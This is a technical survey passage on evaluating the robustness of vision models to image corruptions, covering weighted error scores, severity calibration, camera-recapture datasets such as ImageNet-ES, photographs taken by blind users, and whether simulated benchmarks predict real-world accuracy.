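When the images gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6 percent, which means its answer changed four to five times in 30 frames. Flip probability needs no correct labels, so an operator could measure it on footage from its own cameras. It has to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a flip probability of zero.

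### What equal weighting assumes

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with corruptions weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world. mCE instead weights every corruption type and severity level equally in its average, and leaves out clean images.

Suppose a user has a low-resolution, heavily compressed video feed. ResNet-18 has a higher full mCE than the other model, but its mean CE on pixelation and JPEG is lower, at 82.5 against 84.0. This advantage comes entirely from pixelation, where it scores 80 against 85, since it is slightly worse on JPEG, at 85 against 83. If these are the only two faults, ResNet-18 has the lower mean CE when pixelation makes up more than about 29 percent of the mix.

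The choice also depends on how many frames are clean. Multiplying the CE values by AlexNet's errors gives ordinary error rates. ResNet-18's error rate is about 1.2 percentage points lower than the other network's on an equal mix of the two faults, but 4.4 points higher on clean images. It is therefore the better choice only if at least roughly four-fifths of the frames are degraded. Both networks are long out of date, but the same thing can happen with any two models whose strengths differ.

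A score for a particular use would weight each condition by its share *w* of the images:

$$E_{\text{use}}=w_0E_{\text{clean}}+\sum_{c,s}w_{c,s}E_{c,s},\qquad w_0+\sum_{c,s}w_{c,s}=1$$

Such an average nearly hides rare faults. If a fault affects one frame in 1,000 and raises the error rate from 25 to 85 percent, it adds only 0.06 points to the average, even if those are the frames in which a car hits someone. A worst-case score, which reports the highest error under any tested condition, would reveal the fault.

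Worst-case scores depend on how strong the designer made the hardest test. They also depend on the scale used. In the table above, ResNet-18 has the better worst case by CE, but VGG-19+BN has the better one by plain error rate. For safety, it makes more sense to set a maximum error for each fault that matters and to report the average separately.

How performance declines as severity increases can also be useful. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) reports the relative rise in error from clean images to level 1, the range of errors across levels and the slope of a line fitted to those errors. The rise at level 1 is probably the most informative for a user whose images are usually only slightly degraded.

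### Estimating how often faults occur

Published data on fault frequency are scarce, but operators of camera systems could estimate the weights from their own records. Exposure times and gain settings indicate how often blur and noise are likely, and network logs record bitrates and lost packets. For other faults, people could label a random sample of frames. A fault that affects one frame in 1,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of 10,000, though the count would typically vary by about three by chance. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the sample should come from many separate recordings.

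Software could search large amounts of footage for degraded images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to an object detector to measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of clean images. With one detector, the area under the ROC curve for telling clean images from simulated corruptions rose from 88.6 at severity level 1 to 97.1 at level 5. On images of real heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog, the area ranged from 64 to 91, and from 72 to 97 after training with simulated weather.

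The raw number of alarms from such a monitor would be misleading. If it flags a share *q* of all frames, catches a share *t* of the degraded ones and wrongly flags a share *u* of the clean ones, the true share of degraded frames is

$$p=\frac{q-u}{t-u}$$

Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of degraded frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If it flags 5.85 percent of all frames, only 1 percent are actually degraded. The catch rate, *t*, has to be measured on real degraded images, because the monitor distinguishes simulated faults from clean frames more easily than it distinguishes real weather.

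### Severity levels that do not match

A weighted score also needs severity levels with a known meaning. For their benchmark COCO-Degradation, Becker and colleagues measured the strength of each level by comparing corrupted images with their originals in three ways:

- *PSNR*, the usual score for deblurring and denoising, is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A lower value means a bigger change.
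- *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas, and equals 1 for identical images.
- *Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained neural network and compares its internal responses. It equals 0 for identical images.

The benchmark combines 19 operators in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate failures of cameras and their electronics. The first two families both include a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5.

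| Level | PSNR, ImageNet-C style (dB) | PSNR, image-quality family (dB) | LPIPS, ImageNet-C style | LPIPS, image-quality family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 (no measurable change) | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

Level 1 in the ImageNet-C style is about as strong as level 3 in the image-quality family. Faults at the same level also differ in strength within a family. Among the camera failures at level 3, a white-balance fault has a PSNR of 28.9 dB and a memory fault has 12.0 dB, so the memory fault produces about 49 times as much squared error.

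The steps between levels are also uneven. In the ImageNet-C family, level 3 of the saturation change is milder than level 1, with an LPIPS of 0.083 against 0.112. The gamma fault in the camera family has a PSNR of 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 dB at level 2 and 11.5 dB at level 5, probably because the setting passes close to the normal gamma value at level 2. A model could therefore seem to recover as the level rises.

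Becker and colleagues applied every operator to 5,000 COCO images and tested the detector YOLOv10-m on the results, then repeated the tests with three other detectors. At the same numbered severity level, operators in the ImageNet-C style generally reduced detection scores more than those from image-quality research. The camera and system failures included abrupt collapses that were nearly absent from the other two families.

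The paper attributes the difference between the first two families to their purpose, since ImageNet-C was designed to stress models and the image-quality distortions were designed to cover the range people notice. The measurements suggest that problems with some image-quality operators also contribute. Five of the 24, including impulse noise and colour shift, caused no measurable change at any level. The JPEG operator in the same family has a PSNR of 4.9 dB at level 1, whereas the strongest JPEG setting in the ImageNet-C family has 24.4 dB. A value as low as 4.9 dB is implausible for ordinary compression and points to a software fault. It would be fairer to compare detection scores at equal measured strength than at equal level numbers.

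### Image quality and task difficulty

Two corruptions with the same measured strength can differ in how hard they are for a model. Becker and colleagues describe their measurements as descriptive and do not use them to predict a model's errors. AlexNet's results on ImageNet-C support this caution. Fog and JPEG compression have almost the same average LPIPS, 0.303 and 0.306, but AlexNet's error rate was 82 percent under fog and 61 percent under JPEG compression. Brightness changes alter pixel values far more than defocus blur does, with an average PSNR of 14.2 dB against 22.5 dB, but AlexNet's error rate was only 57 percent under brightness changes, compared with 82 percent under defocus blur. The comparison is rough because the strength measurements come from COCO images and the errors from ImageNet.

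The measures are more useful for checking the severity levels of a single corruption, although in camera tracking a higher level does not always make the task harder. All three measures also need the clean original image, so they can't assign a severity level to a photograph from a real camera.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with a continuous scale. They used *visual information fidelity* (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information remains, and defined the visual change as *v* = max(0, 1 − VIF). They corrupted images at random strengths, measured *v* for each one, fitted a falling curve *a*(*v*) to the model's accuracy and took the area under it:

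$$R=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

For the nine corruption types compared, ImageNet-C covered between 33 and 59 percent of this scale. Almost none of its Gaussian noise images had a value of *v* below 0.5, so the test left out mild noise. This affected the ranking of two classifiers trained on artistically restyled photographs. One was more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, and the other was more accurate over the full scale.

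Spreading the test evenly over *v* assumes that images in real use are spread evenly too, which they may not be. Shen and colleagues note that users can choose other weights, for example to favour heavy snow for a system in the Arctic. Their results also show again that corruptions causing equal visual change can differ in difficulty. People coped equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but at values of *v* above 0.8 the models did better under uniform noise.

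### Severity relative to the task

*CrowdCC* sets the strength of six corruptions according to the distance between people's heads. For each image, it measures every head's average distance to its three nearest neighbours and takes the median as the spacing. The three levels of motion blur have lengths of 5, 15 and 25 percent of this spacing. The strongest blur is therefore 4.3 pixels long at the typical spacing of 17 pixels in the dataset ShanghaiTech A, and 8.3 pixels long at the typical spacing of 33 pixels in ShanghaiTech B.

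Task-relative severity levels are more comparable between images, since a blur of 8 pixels might merge heads in a dense crowd and leave them separate in a sparse one. However, the levels no longer correspond to fixed camera movements and exposure times, because camera shake doesn't depend on how dense the crowd is. These levels are suitable for studying how models fail, but forecasting how often models will fail requires fault strengths taken from real cameras.

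Spacing also does not make different corruptions equally strong. Blur of distant people raised the counting error by 99 percent on average across all models and levels, while a cast shadow raised it by 12 percent. These averages depend on the chosen strengths. The blur raised the error by 18 percent at its lightest level and by 182 percent at its strongest.

### Choosing corruptions and removing duplicates

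A designer can start from causes instead of available software. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of ways a computer-vision system can go wrong. They kept the 954 entries, out of 1,470, that concern single images and matched them to 50 image changes from two software collections. Of the 50 changes, 45 corresponded to a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They tested eight, at most one per checklist entry.

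Several corruptions may still measure the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, test this by training. They train three identical networks: one on clean images only, one with corruption *c*₁ added to half of its images, and one with corruption *c*₂ added in the same way. They then divide each network's accuracy under a corruption by its clean accuracy to get a robustness *R*. The overlap is

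$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{(1)}-R_{c_2}^{(0)}}{R_{c_2}^{(2)}-R_{c_2}^{(0)}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{(2)}-R_{c_1}^{(0)}}{R_{c_1}^{(1)}-R_{c_1}^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

where (0) is the network trained on clean images and (1) and (2) are those trained with *c*₁ and *c*₂. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 40 percent of its accuracy under *c*₂, training on *c*₂ raises this to 80 percent and training on *c*₁ raises it to 60. The first fraction is then 0.5, because training on *c*₁ gives half the benefit of training on *c*₂ itself. A score of 1 means complete overlap, and 0 means that neither kind of training helps with the other corruption.

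ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise overlapped strongly with each other, and blur, pixelation and JPEG also overlapped with them. Noise, blur and pixelation make up eight of the 15 types, so a method that helps with fine texture can improve more than half of the scores averaged in the mCE. DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images with altered neural networks, lowered the mean CE by 22 points on these eight types and by 10 on the other seven. It did worse than ordinary training on two corruptions that had no overlap with ImageNet-C. Its CE was 60, compared with 53 for ordinary training, when a plain border covered the edges of the image, and 72 compared with 63 when a plain square covered part of it.

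Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already included. This would balance the types of weakness the benchmark tests, but that balance might not match real use. If most of a camera's faults are blur, for example, blur should make up a large share of the score.

*CrowdCC* has another reason for keeping similar corruptions, which is that they can need different remedies. Its analysis compares how strongly each corruption affects the different models, without retraining them. Among 253 pairs of corruptions, lens flare and haze had the highest correlation, 0.944. But haze arises in the air and lens flare inside the optics, so a lens hood might reduce flare but can't remove haze. A benchmark can accommodate both positions by reporting the two results separately and giving the pair one shared weight in the final score.

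The tested model must also match the deployed one, including in numerical precision. Small devices often run models with 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. In 104 comparisons in *CrowdCC*, switching to 8-bit numbers changed the relative loss from corruption by a median of 1.9 percentage points, in no consistent direction. On ShanghaiTech A, STEERER-HRNet had the lowest error under corruption at full precision, but PET had the lowest with 8-bit numbers.

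### When the correct answer changes

A corruption test is fair only if the label is still correct for the corrupted image. If a crop leaves 75 of 100 people in the picture, a model that counts 75 is right, but the original label would give it an error of 25. Seven of the 23 corruptions in *CrowdCC* crop, warp or cover the crowd, and the benchmark removes the lost heads from the labels. The lost heads made up a median of 9.4 percent of the heads and as much as 80 percent in one setting. The benchmark also divides the error by the share of heads that remain, so an error of 6 among the remaining 75 people counts as 8.

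COCO-Degradation does not make this correction for its elastic transformation, which stretches parts of the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were. Becker and colleagues warn that the measured loss then reflects mismatched labels as well as the detector's errors. The off-centre blur kernels that Sayed and Brostow corrected caused the same kind of mismatch.

Noise and blur leave everything in an image in place but can hide the details needed to answer correctly. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C's corruptions range from "negligible to pulverizing", and at the strong end an object may no longer be recognisable. Hu and colleagues therefore set limits by testing people. About 2,000 participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and said whether it contained a car. The limit for each corruption was the amount of visual change at which the participants' accuracy fell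 significantly. This change was measured on nearly the same VIF-based scale that Shen and colleagues later used. Up to that limit, a model should be as accurate as it is on uncorrupted images.

| Corruption | Limit on ImageNet photographs | Limit on CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people can lose less detail before they stop recognising what is shown. Hu and colleagues state that a limit holds only for the task and kind of image they measured it on. People can often recognise a car from a vague shape, so the high limits for ImageNet photographs would probably be too generous for telling dog breeds apart.

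A model also passes the test only if the data show that it meets the requirement. ResNet-50's measured accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise within the human limit. The statistical uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 1.5 points, so the model failed even though its true loss could have been zero.

A corrupted image can still contain enough information to identify it when people cannot. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 judgements of corrupted images from 7,718 people, who saw each image for 0.2 seconds. Under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85, the three best models were more accurate than people. It is therefore reasonable to require models to handle corruption at least up to the human limit, but a benchmark that discards every image beyond that limit will miss differences between the strongest models.

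## Test sets photographed with real camera settings

To check simulated faults against real ones, researchers need real photographs with known correct labels. They can recapture existing images by photographing them on a screen or on paper under controlled light and camera settings. They can also collect photographs that people took for their own purposes and label them afterwards.

### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

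*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes how researchers built the ImageNet-ES dataset in a dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera. They selected 10 pictures from each of 200 ImageNet classes and photographed all 2,000 on the screen, with the lamps on and then off. They used 64 manual settings for the 1,000 validation pictures and 27 for the 1,000 test pictures. The test settings combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The researchers also took five shots of each picture in each light with auto exposure, which lets the camera choose the settings. The dataset contains 202,000 photographs in total.

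The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 11 models tested in 2024. The last column uses the manual setting that turned out best on the test photographs.

| Model | Original files | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
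| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Choosing the setting well recovered most of the lost accuracy. EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, did better at its best setting than OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, did under auto exposure. The researchers picked the best setting in hindsight, but they used one setting for a thousand pictures, so luck can't explain gains of up to 48 points. The best setting is hard to find in advance because it depends on the light. At some manual settings, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by as much as 18 points.

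The strong models' results also show that the screen itself lowered scores very little. At the best setting, DINOv2-g scored only half a point lower than it did on the original files.

### Training on captured photographs

The researchers also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the original files of the validation pictures, then repeated the training after replacing half of these files with photographs from the validation set. They left out photographs too distorted to identify. The table shows accuracies in percent, and its digital changes include AugMix and DeepAugment.

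| Training images | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with cropping and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Originals with digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half captured photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half captured photographs, with digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training on digitally altered images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on captured photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by 0.8 points on ImageNet-C. Some of the 6.2-point gain may come from fitting the network to the equipment, since the training and test photographs were taken in the same room with the same screen and camera. Training a third network on well-exposed photographs of the screen would show how much of the gain comes from this effect and how much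 from tolerance of bad exposure.

### ImageNet-ES Diverse: photographs of prints

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC. They fixed each sheet 28 centimetres from the same model of camera, a Canon EOS RP, and photographed it in six kinds of light. In each light they used the same 27 manual settings and took five auto-exposure shots, for a total of 192,000 photographs. They dropped the lights-off condition because it produced black images.

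Lens, a method that was tested on both datasets, takes several photographs of a scene at different settings and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. It needs no labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over 12 model configurations.

| Photograph used | Screen (%) | Print (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Average of 27 settings | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Lens, choosing from 27 settings | 85.6 | 59.8 |
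| Best setting for each picture and model, in hindsight | 95.4 | 77.3 |

The same models scored 90.7 percent on the original files. The hindsight figure for the screen is higher because a model gets credit if it classifies any one of 27 photographs correctly. Some of those correct answers are luck, so the figure is a generous upper limit on what camera control could achieve.

Lens also needs time to take its photographs, 2.41 seconds for all 27 and 0.16 seconds for the 18 with the shortest capture times. For EfficientNet-B0, using only those 18 worked as well on the screen but cut accuracy on prints from 39.6 to 31.4 percent, probably because prints in dim light need long exposures.

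More recent results follow the same pattern. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It scored 87.6 percent on the original files, but only 49.0 percent on the screen set and 37.7 percent on the print set when the camera used auto exposure. Their method, which chooses several settings whose photographs resemble ordinary images in the model's internal features and then takes a vote, reached 87.9 percent on the screen set and 67.3 percent on the print set. Altering the brightness and colour of the auto-exposure photographs in software did not help, presumably because this could not restore detail lost at the sensor. CLIP dates from 2021, so these scores don't indicate how accurate current models would be.

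### How the print set-up changes the result

In November 2026, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested how far the print results depend on how the prints were made and framed (*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*). They printed 20 of the source pictures at two sizes and photographed each print with a Sony camera, using two zoom settings, five light levels and the same 27 manual settings. The small prints follow their best reconstruction of the original procedure, which makes a typical 500-pixel picture about 2 centimetres wide. The large prints are 13 centimetres wide. The table averages accuracy over 12 model configurations.

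| Set-up, same 20 pictures | Auto exposure (%) | Lens (%) | Best setting in hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |

Printing the pictures larger added 32 points under auto exposure in the wide view, more than most model changes would. Lens's 21-point advantage disappeared in all four new set-ups. Twenty pictures are too few for auto exposure's small leads to show that it is better, but they should have been enough to reveal a 21-point advantage.

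Yuan and colleagues could not isolate the cause because their camera, lamps and printing material all differed from the originals. They suggest a metering error as one possible cause. If a small picture sits on a large white sheet, auto exposure may darken the whole frame to compensate for the bright sheet, leaving the picture too dark. The published auto-exposure photographs often look dark.

The camera might have made the opposite error with the screen set, overexposing a bright picture in a dark room. Eight of the 11 models in the 2024 study did worse under auto exposure than on the average manual setting, which is hard to explain if the camera was metering the picture properly. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* attributes the poor results to auto exposure being designed for human taste. But most training photographs also came from cameras using auto exposure, so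 a metering error seems at least as likely.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, in three kinds of light. Accuracy averaged 62.5 percent with auto exposure and 51.4 percent with Lens. There were only 12 combinations of object and light, so each one accounts for 8.3 points of a vision model's accuracy. Lens also had 288 settings to choose from in this test, which gave it more chances to pick a photograph that the vision model misclassified with high confidence.

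### What photographs of pictures leave out

In both recapture sets the camera and the picture stay still, so a longer exposure adds light but no motion blur. The turning camera from the section on motion blur, which left a 16-pixel streak at 1/60 second, would leave a 240-pixel streak at 1/4 second. A control method developed on these datasets could learn to choose exposures that would severely blur a moving robot's images. Baek and colleagues list moving scenes as future work.

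Aperture has a similar problem. A wider aperture normally blurs whatever is in front of or behind the point of focus, but a flat picture is all at about the same distance from the camera, so the aperture mainly controls brightness.

The source pictures also limit the range of light. If a window in the original file is plain white, a shorter exposure only turns it grey, whereas in a real room it could recover the view outside. Paper narrows the range further, since even black ink reflects some light. Photographs of a screen can pick up its pixel grid, and prints have visible ink dots. Baek and colleagues tried three print resolutions and chose the one with the least distortion, but Yuan and colleagues still saw less fine detail in the published crops than in their own. Any blur, noise or compression in the source picture remains in the photograph.

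Many of the 27 settings are extreme. If the sensor never saturated, the brightest setting would produce an image about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest. In any one light, at most 10 settings can come within a factor of four of the correct exposure, so an average over all 27 describes the grid of settings more than the photographs a user would take. The ISO values also vary widely, from 200 to 12,800 in the ImageNet-ES validation set. In a collection of Flickr photographs used by *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), they run from 50 to 3,200.

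Some of the resulting photographs contain almost nothing to recognise, and it helps to report these separately. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 44 classifiers, does this by sorting the capture conditions into mild, severe and extreme groups. A group defined by low accuracy can still include recognisable photographs that models often misclassify, so people should check the photographs too.

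Finally, both datasets depend on one model of camera. A control method tuned on that camera may work less well on others, as Rim and colleagues found with simulated blur.

### Photographs from the field

Blind people use the phone application VizWiz to send photographs to remote helpers, often with a question. They can't check their pictures, so many of the photographs have natural faults. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), five crowdworkers labelled each of 39,181 photographs for faults such as blur, bad exposure, obstruction, poor framing and rotation.

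In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) turned part of this collection into a classification test called VizWiz-Classification. They searched the photographs' captions for ImageNet categories and had three workers check the objects in each candidate. This left 8,900 photographs in 200 categories, and 7,147 of the photographs have fault labels. Of those, 3,755 are poorly framed and 2,528 are blurred. ImageNet-C doesn't include poor framing, the most common problem for these users.

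Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models. The most accurate, VOLO-d5, scored 87.0 percent on ImageNet, 59.7 percent on the VizWiz photographs labelled clean and 51.8 percent on those labelled faulty. About 27 points of the 35-point drop from ImageNet to the faulty photographs therefore occur without any labelled fault. The VizWiz photographs differ from ImageNet's in their objects, surroundings and viewpoints, any of which could make them harder. Comparing only ImageNet with the faulty photographs would overstate the effect of image quality, because the clean and faulty VizWiz scores differ by only 8 points.

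Even those 8 points are uncertain. Two of the five workers were enough to label a photograph either clean or faulty, so at least 1,995 photographs are in both groups. This overlap probably makes the effect of faults look smaller than it is. But the groups also contain different objects, and no photograph has a clean version taken at the same moment. Averaged over the models, obstruction lowered scores by 17.5 points and blur by 6.0. The labels don't record how strong each fault was, so blur may have had a smaller effect because much of it was slight.

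Faults also occur together. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models, which describe images in words, on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. The best, GPT-4.1, identified 98.5 percent of the products in good photographs and 74.9 percent in flawed ones. Of the flawed photographs, 59 percent had more than one fault. GPT-4.1 scored 57.3 percent on photographs with blur and rotation, but 63.6 percent on those that were also badly framed. Bad framing is unlikely to have helped, and because the two groups are small (75 and 132 photographs) and show different products, chance or easier products could explain the difference.

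Garg and colleagues used regression to estimate the effect of each fault and of their combinations, and *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) does something similar for CLIP. Regression can adjust only for differences that someone has recorded, such as a rounded label or a block of small print, and not for unrecorded ones, such as how familiar a model is with a brand.

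Selection affects these datasets too. Garg and colleagues kept only photographs that most crowdworkers could recognise, and Bafghi and Gurari relied on captions that named the object. The worst photographs were therefore unlikely to be selected, whereas the recapture sets include frames that are almost black.

### Control, realism, cost and pairing

| | Simulation | Recapture | Field collection |
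|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Full choice of fault and strength | Full choice of light and settings, but the screen or print adds its own effects | None over the fault, its strength or the subject |
| Realism | Depends on how well the software models a camera | Real lens, sensor and ISP, with a flat and motionless subject | Real subjects and faults, in the mix that one group of users produces |
| Cost | Mostly computing time | A studio, and many hours of photography | Finding photographs, then paying people to label objects and faults |
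| Pairing | Exact clean original | Original file, plus other photographs of the same picture | Usually none |

The time and labor needed for recapture grow quickly. ImageNet-ES needed a one-second pause between settings, and those pauses alone add up to about 50 hours. For the print set, people also had to mount 1,000 sheets by hand.

When a test set is made by rephotographing images from a screen or print, a badly exposed photograph is better compared with a well-exposed photograph of the same screen image or print than with the original file. Both photographs share any damage from the display or printing, whereas a comparison with the original file mixes that damage with the effect of exposure.

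Photographs of real scenes can also be paired with clean versions. Rim and colleagues did this for motion blur, but their two-camera rig is special hardware. For exposure and noise, a tripod is enough as long as nothing moves. Yuan and colleagues recommend photographing real scenes in several kinds of controlled light and at several camera settings. Motion blur could be added to such a test set by using a motorised mount that repeats the same camera movement. A sharp photograph taken with the mount stopped along its path could serve as the clean version.

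## Whether simulated tests predict results on real images

Researchers check whether a benchmark predicts real-world results by testing many models on both simulated corruptions and real photographs, then calculating how strongly the two sets of scores correlate. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A high correlation can mislead, because models that recognise clean images well usually recognise other images well too.

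The *partial correlation* measures what remains after allowing for clean accuracy. If *s* is accuracy on simulated corruptions, *p* is accuracy on real photographs and *c* is clean accuracy, it is

$$r_{sp\cdot c}=\frac{r_{sp}-r_{sc}\,r_{pc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{pc}^2)}}$$

Suppose simulated and real scores each have a correlation of 0.95 with clean accuracy, and 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between them, controlling for clean accuracy, is (0.90 − 0.9025)/0.0975, or about −0.03. Despite the 0.90 correlation, the simulated scores add almost nothing to a prediction of real scores from clean accuracy, which developers already know.

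### Effective robustness

Rohan Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, built a similar control into their measure of robustness. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, and compared each model's clean accuracy with its accuracy on a second test set. After rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), they fitted a straight line. The line gives β(*x*), the accuracy on the second set that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy *x*. The *effective robustness* of a model *f* is its distance above or below that expectation:

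$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

If the line predicts 64 percent for a model with 76 percent clean accuracy, and the model scores 66 percent, its effective robustness is 2 points. Relative mCE is also meant to remove the effect of clean accuracy, but it does so by subtraction, as if every model should lose the same number of points. Effective robustness instead uses the standard models to estimate how much a model of a given accuracy normally loses.

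A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, meaning versions trained on images that an attacker has altered. On one video test, these versions averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy was 8.5 points below the ordinary network's. They scored higher than the line predicts for their low starting accuracy, but the ordinary network started so much higher that it was still more accurate.

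### Correlations across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. These included seven natural distribution shifts, their term for comparisons with unmodified images. The table shows how effective robustness to simulated corruptions correlated with effective robustness to each natural shift. It excludes the standard models because they define the line from which effective robustness is measured.

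| Real test set | What it contains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Selected video frames | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust | Selected frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | The frame near each selected one that the model handles worst | 0.65 |
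| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | The same for YouTube videos | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 0.02 |

The main text gives 0.24 for ImageNetV2, from a slightly different calculation, and concludes that simulated robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. For example, training ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6 to 58.3 percent, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

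The correlation for ImageNetV2 is low partly because effective robustness on this set varies only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points across all the models. Clean accuracy predicts the standard models' scores almost perfectly. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move a model's score by about half a point. This noise weakens any correlation, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

The average over all corruptions also hides large differences between them. Robustness to JPEG compression correlated at 0.80 with robustness to the worst nearby frame in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, while robustness to contrast changes correlated at −0.61. Adversarial training probably explains much of both figures. It makes models resistant to small changes in pixels, including those between neighbouring frames, but more sensitive to changes in contrast. A group of models trained in the same way can therefore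 create a strong correlation that may not hold for other models.

Software details also mattered. Results on defocus blur had a correlation of −0.04 with results on ObjectNet when the researchers' own code blurred the images in memory, but 0.39 when they used ImageNet-C's stored files. The two versions differ in JPEG compression and blurring code, so either could explain the gap in correlation.

Training can improve a model's score on a simulated fault without improving its score on real images much, even when the two scores are clearly correlated. Taori and colleagues trained a model on images with altered colour saturation, which cut its loss of accuracy under that corruption from 12 points to 1. On video, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the model without this training. Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour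 changes. The corresponding correlations for effective robustness were between 0.1 and 0.5. Taori and colleagues suggest that Gu's figures were higher because better models did better on both tests, and because the two studies prepared their video frames differently.

### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied to an early version of this argument. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs in 100 classes. Every method that had improved results on ImageNet-C also improved results on this set, called Real Blurry Images.

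*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) lists the error rates of ten models. The table also gives their error rates on clean ImageNet images. Simulated blur is the average of ImageNet-C's defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. Lower values are better.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Simulated blur (%) | Real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With pretraining on a larger dataset | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
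| With self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| With adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| With speckle noise in training | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| With training images restyled as artworks | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
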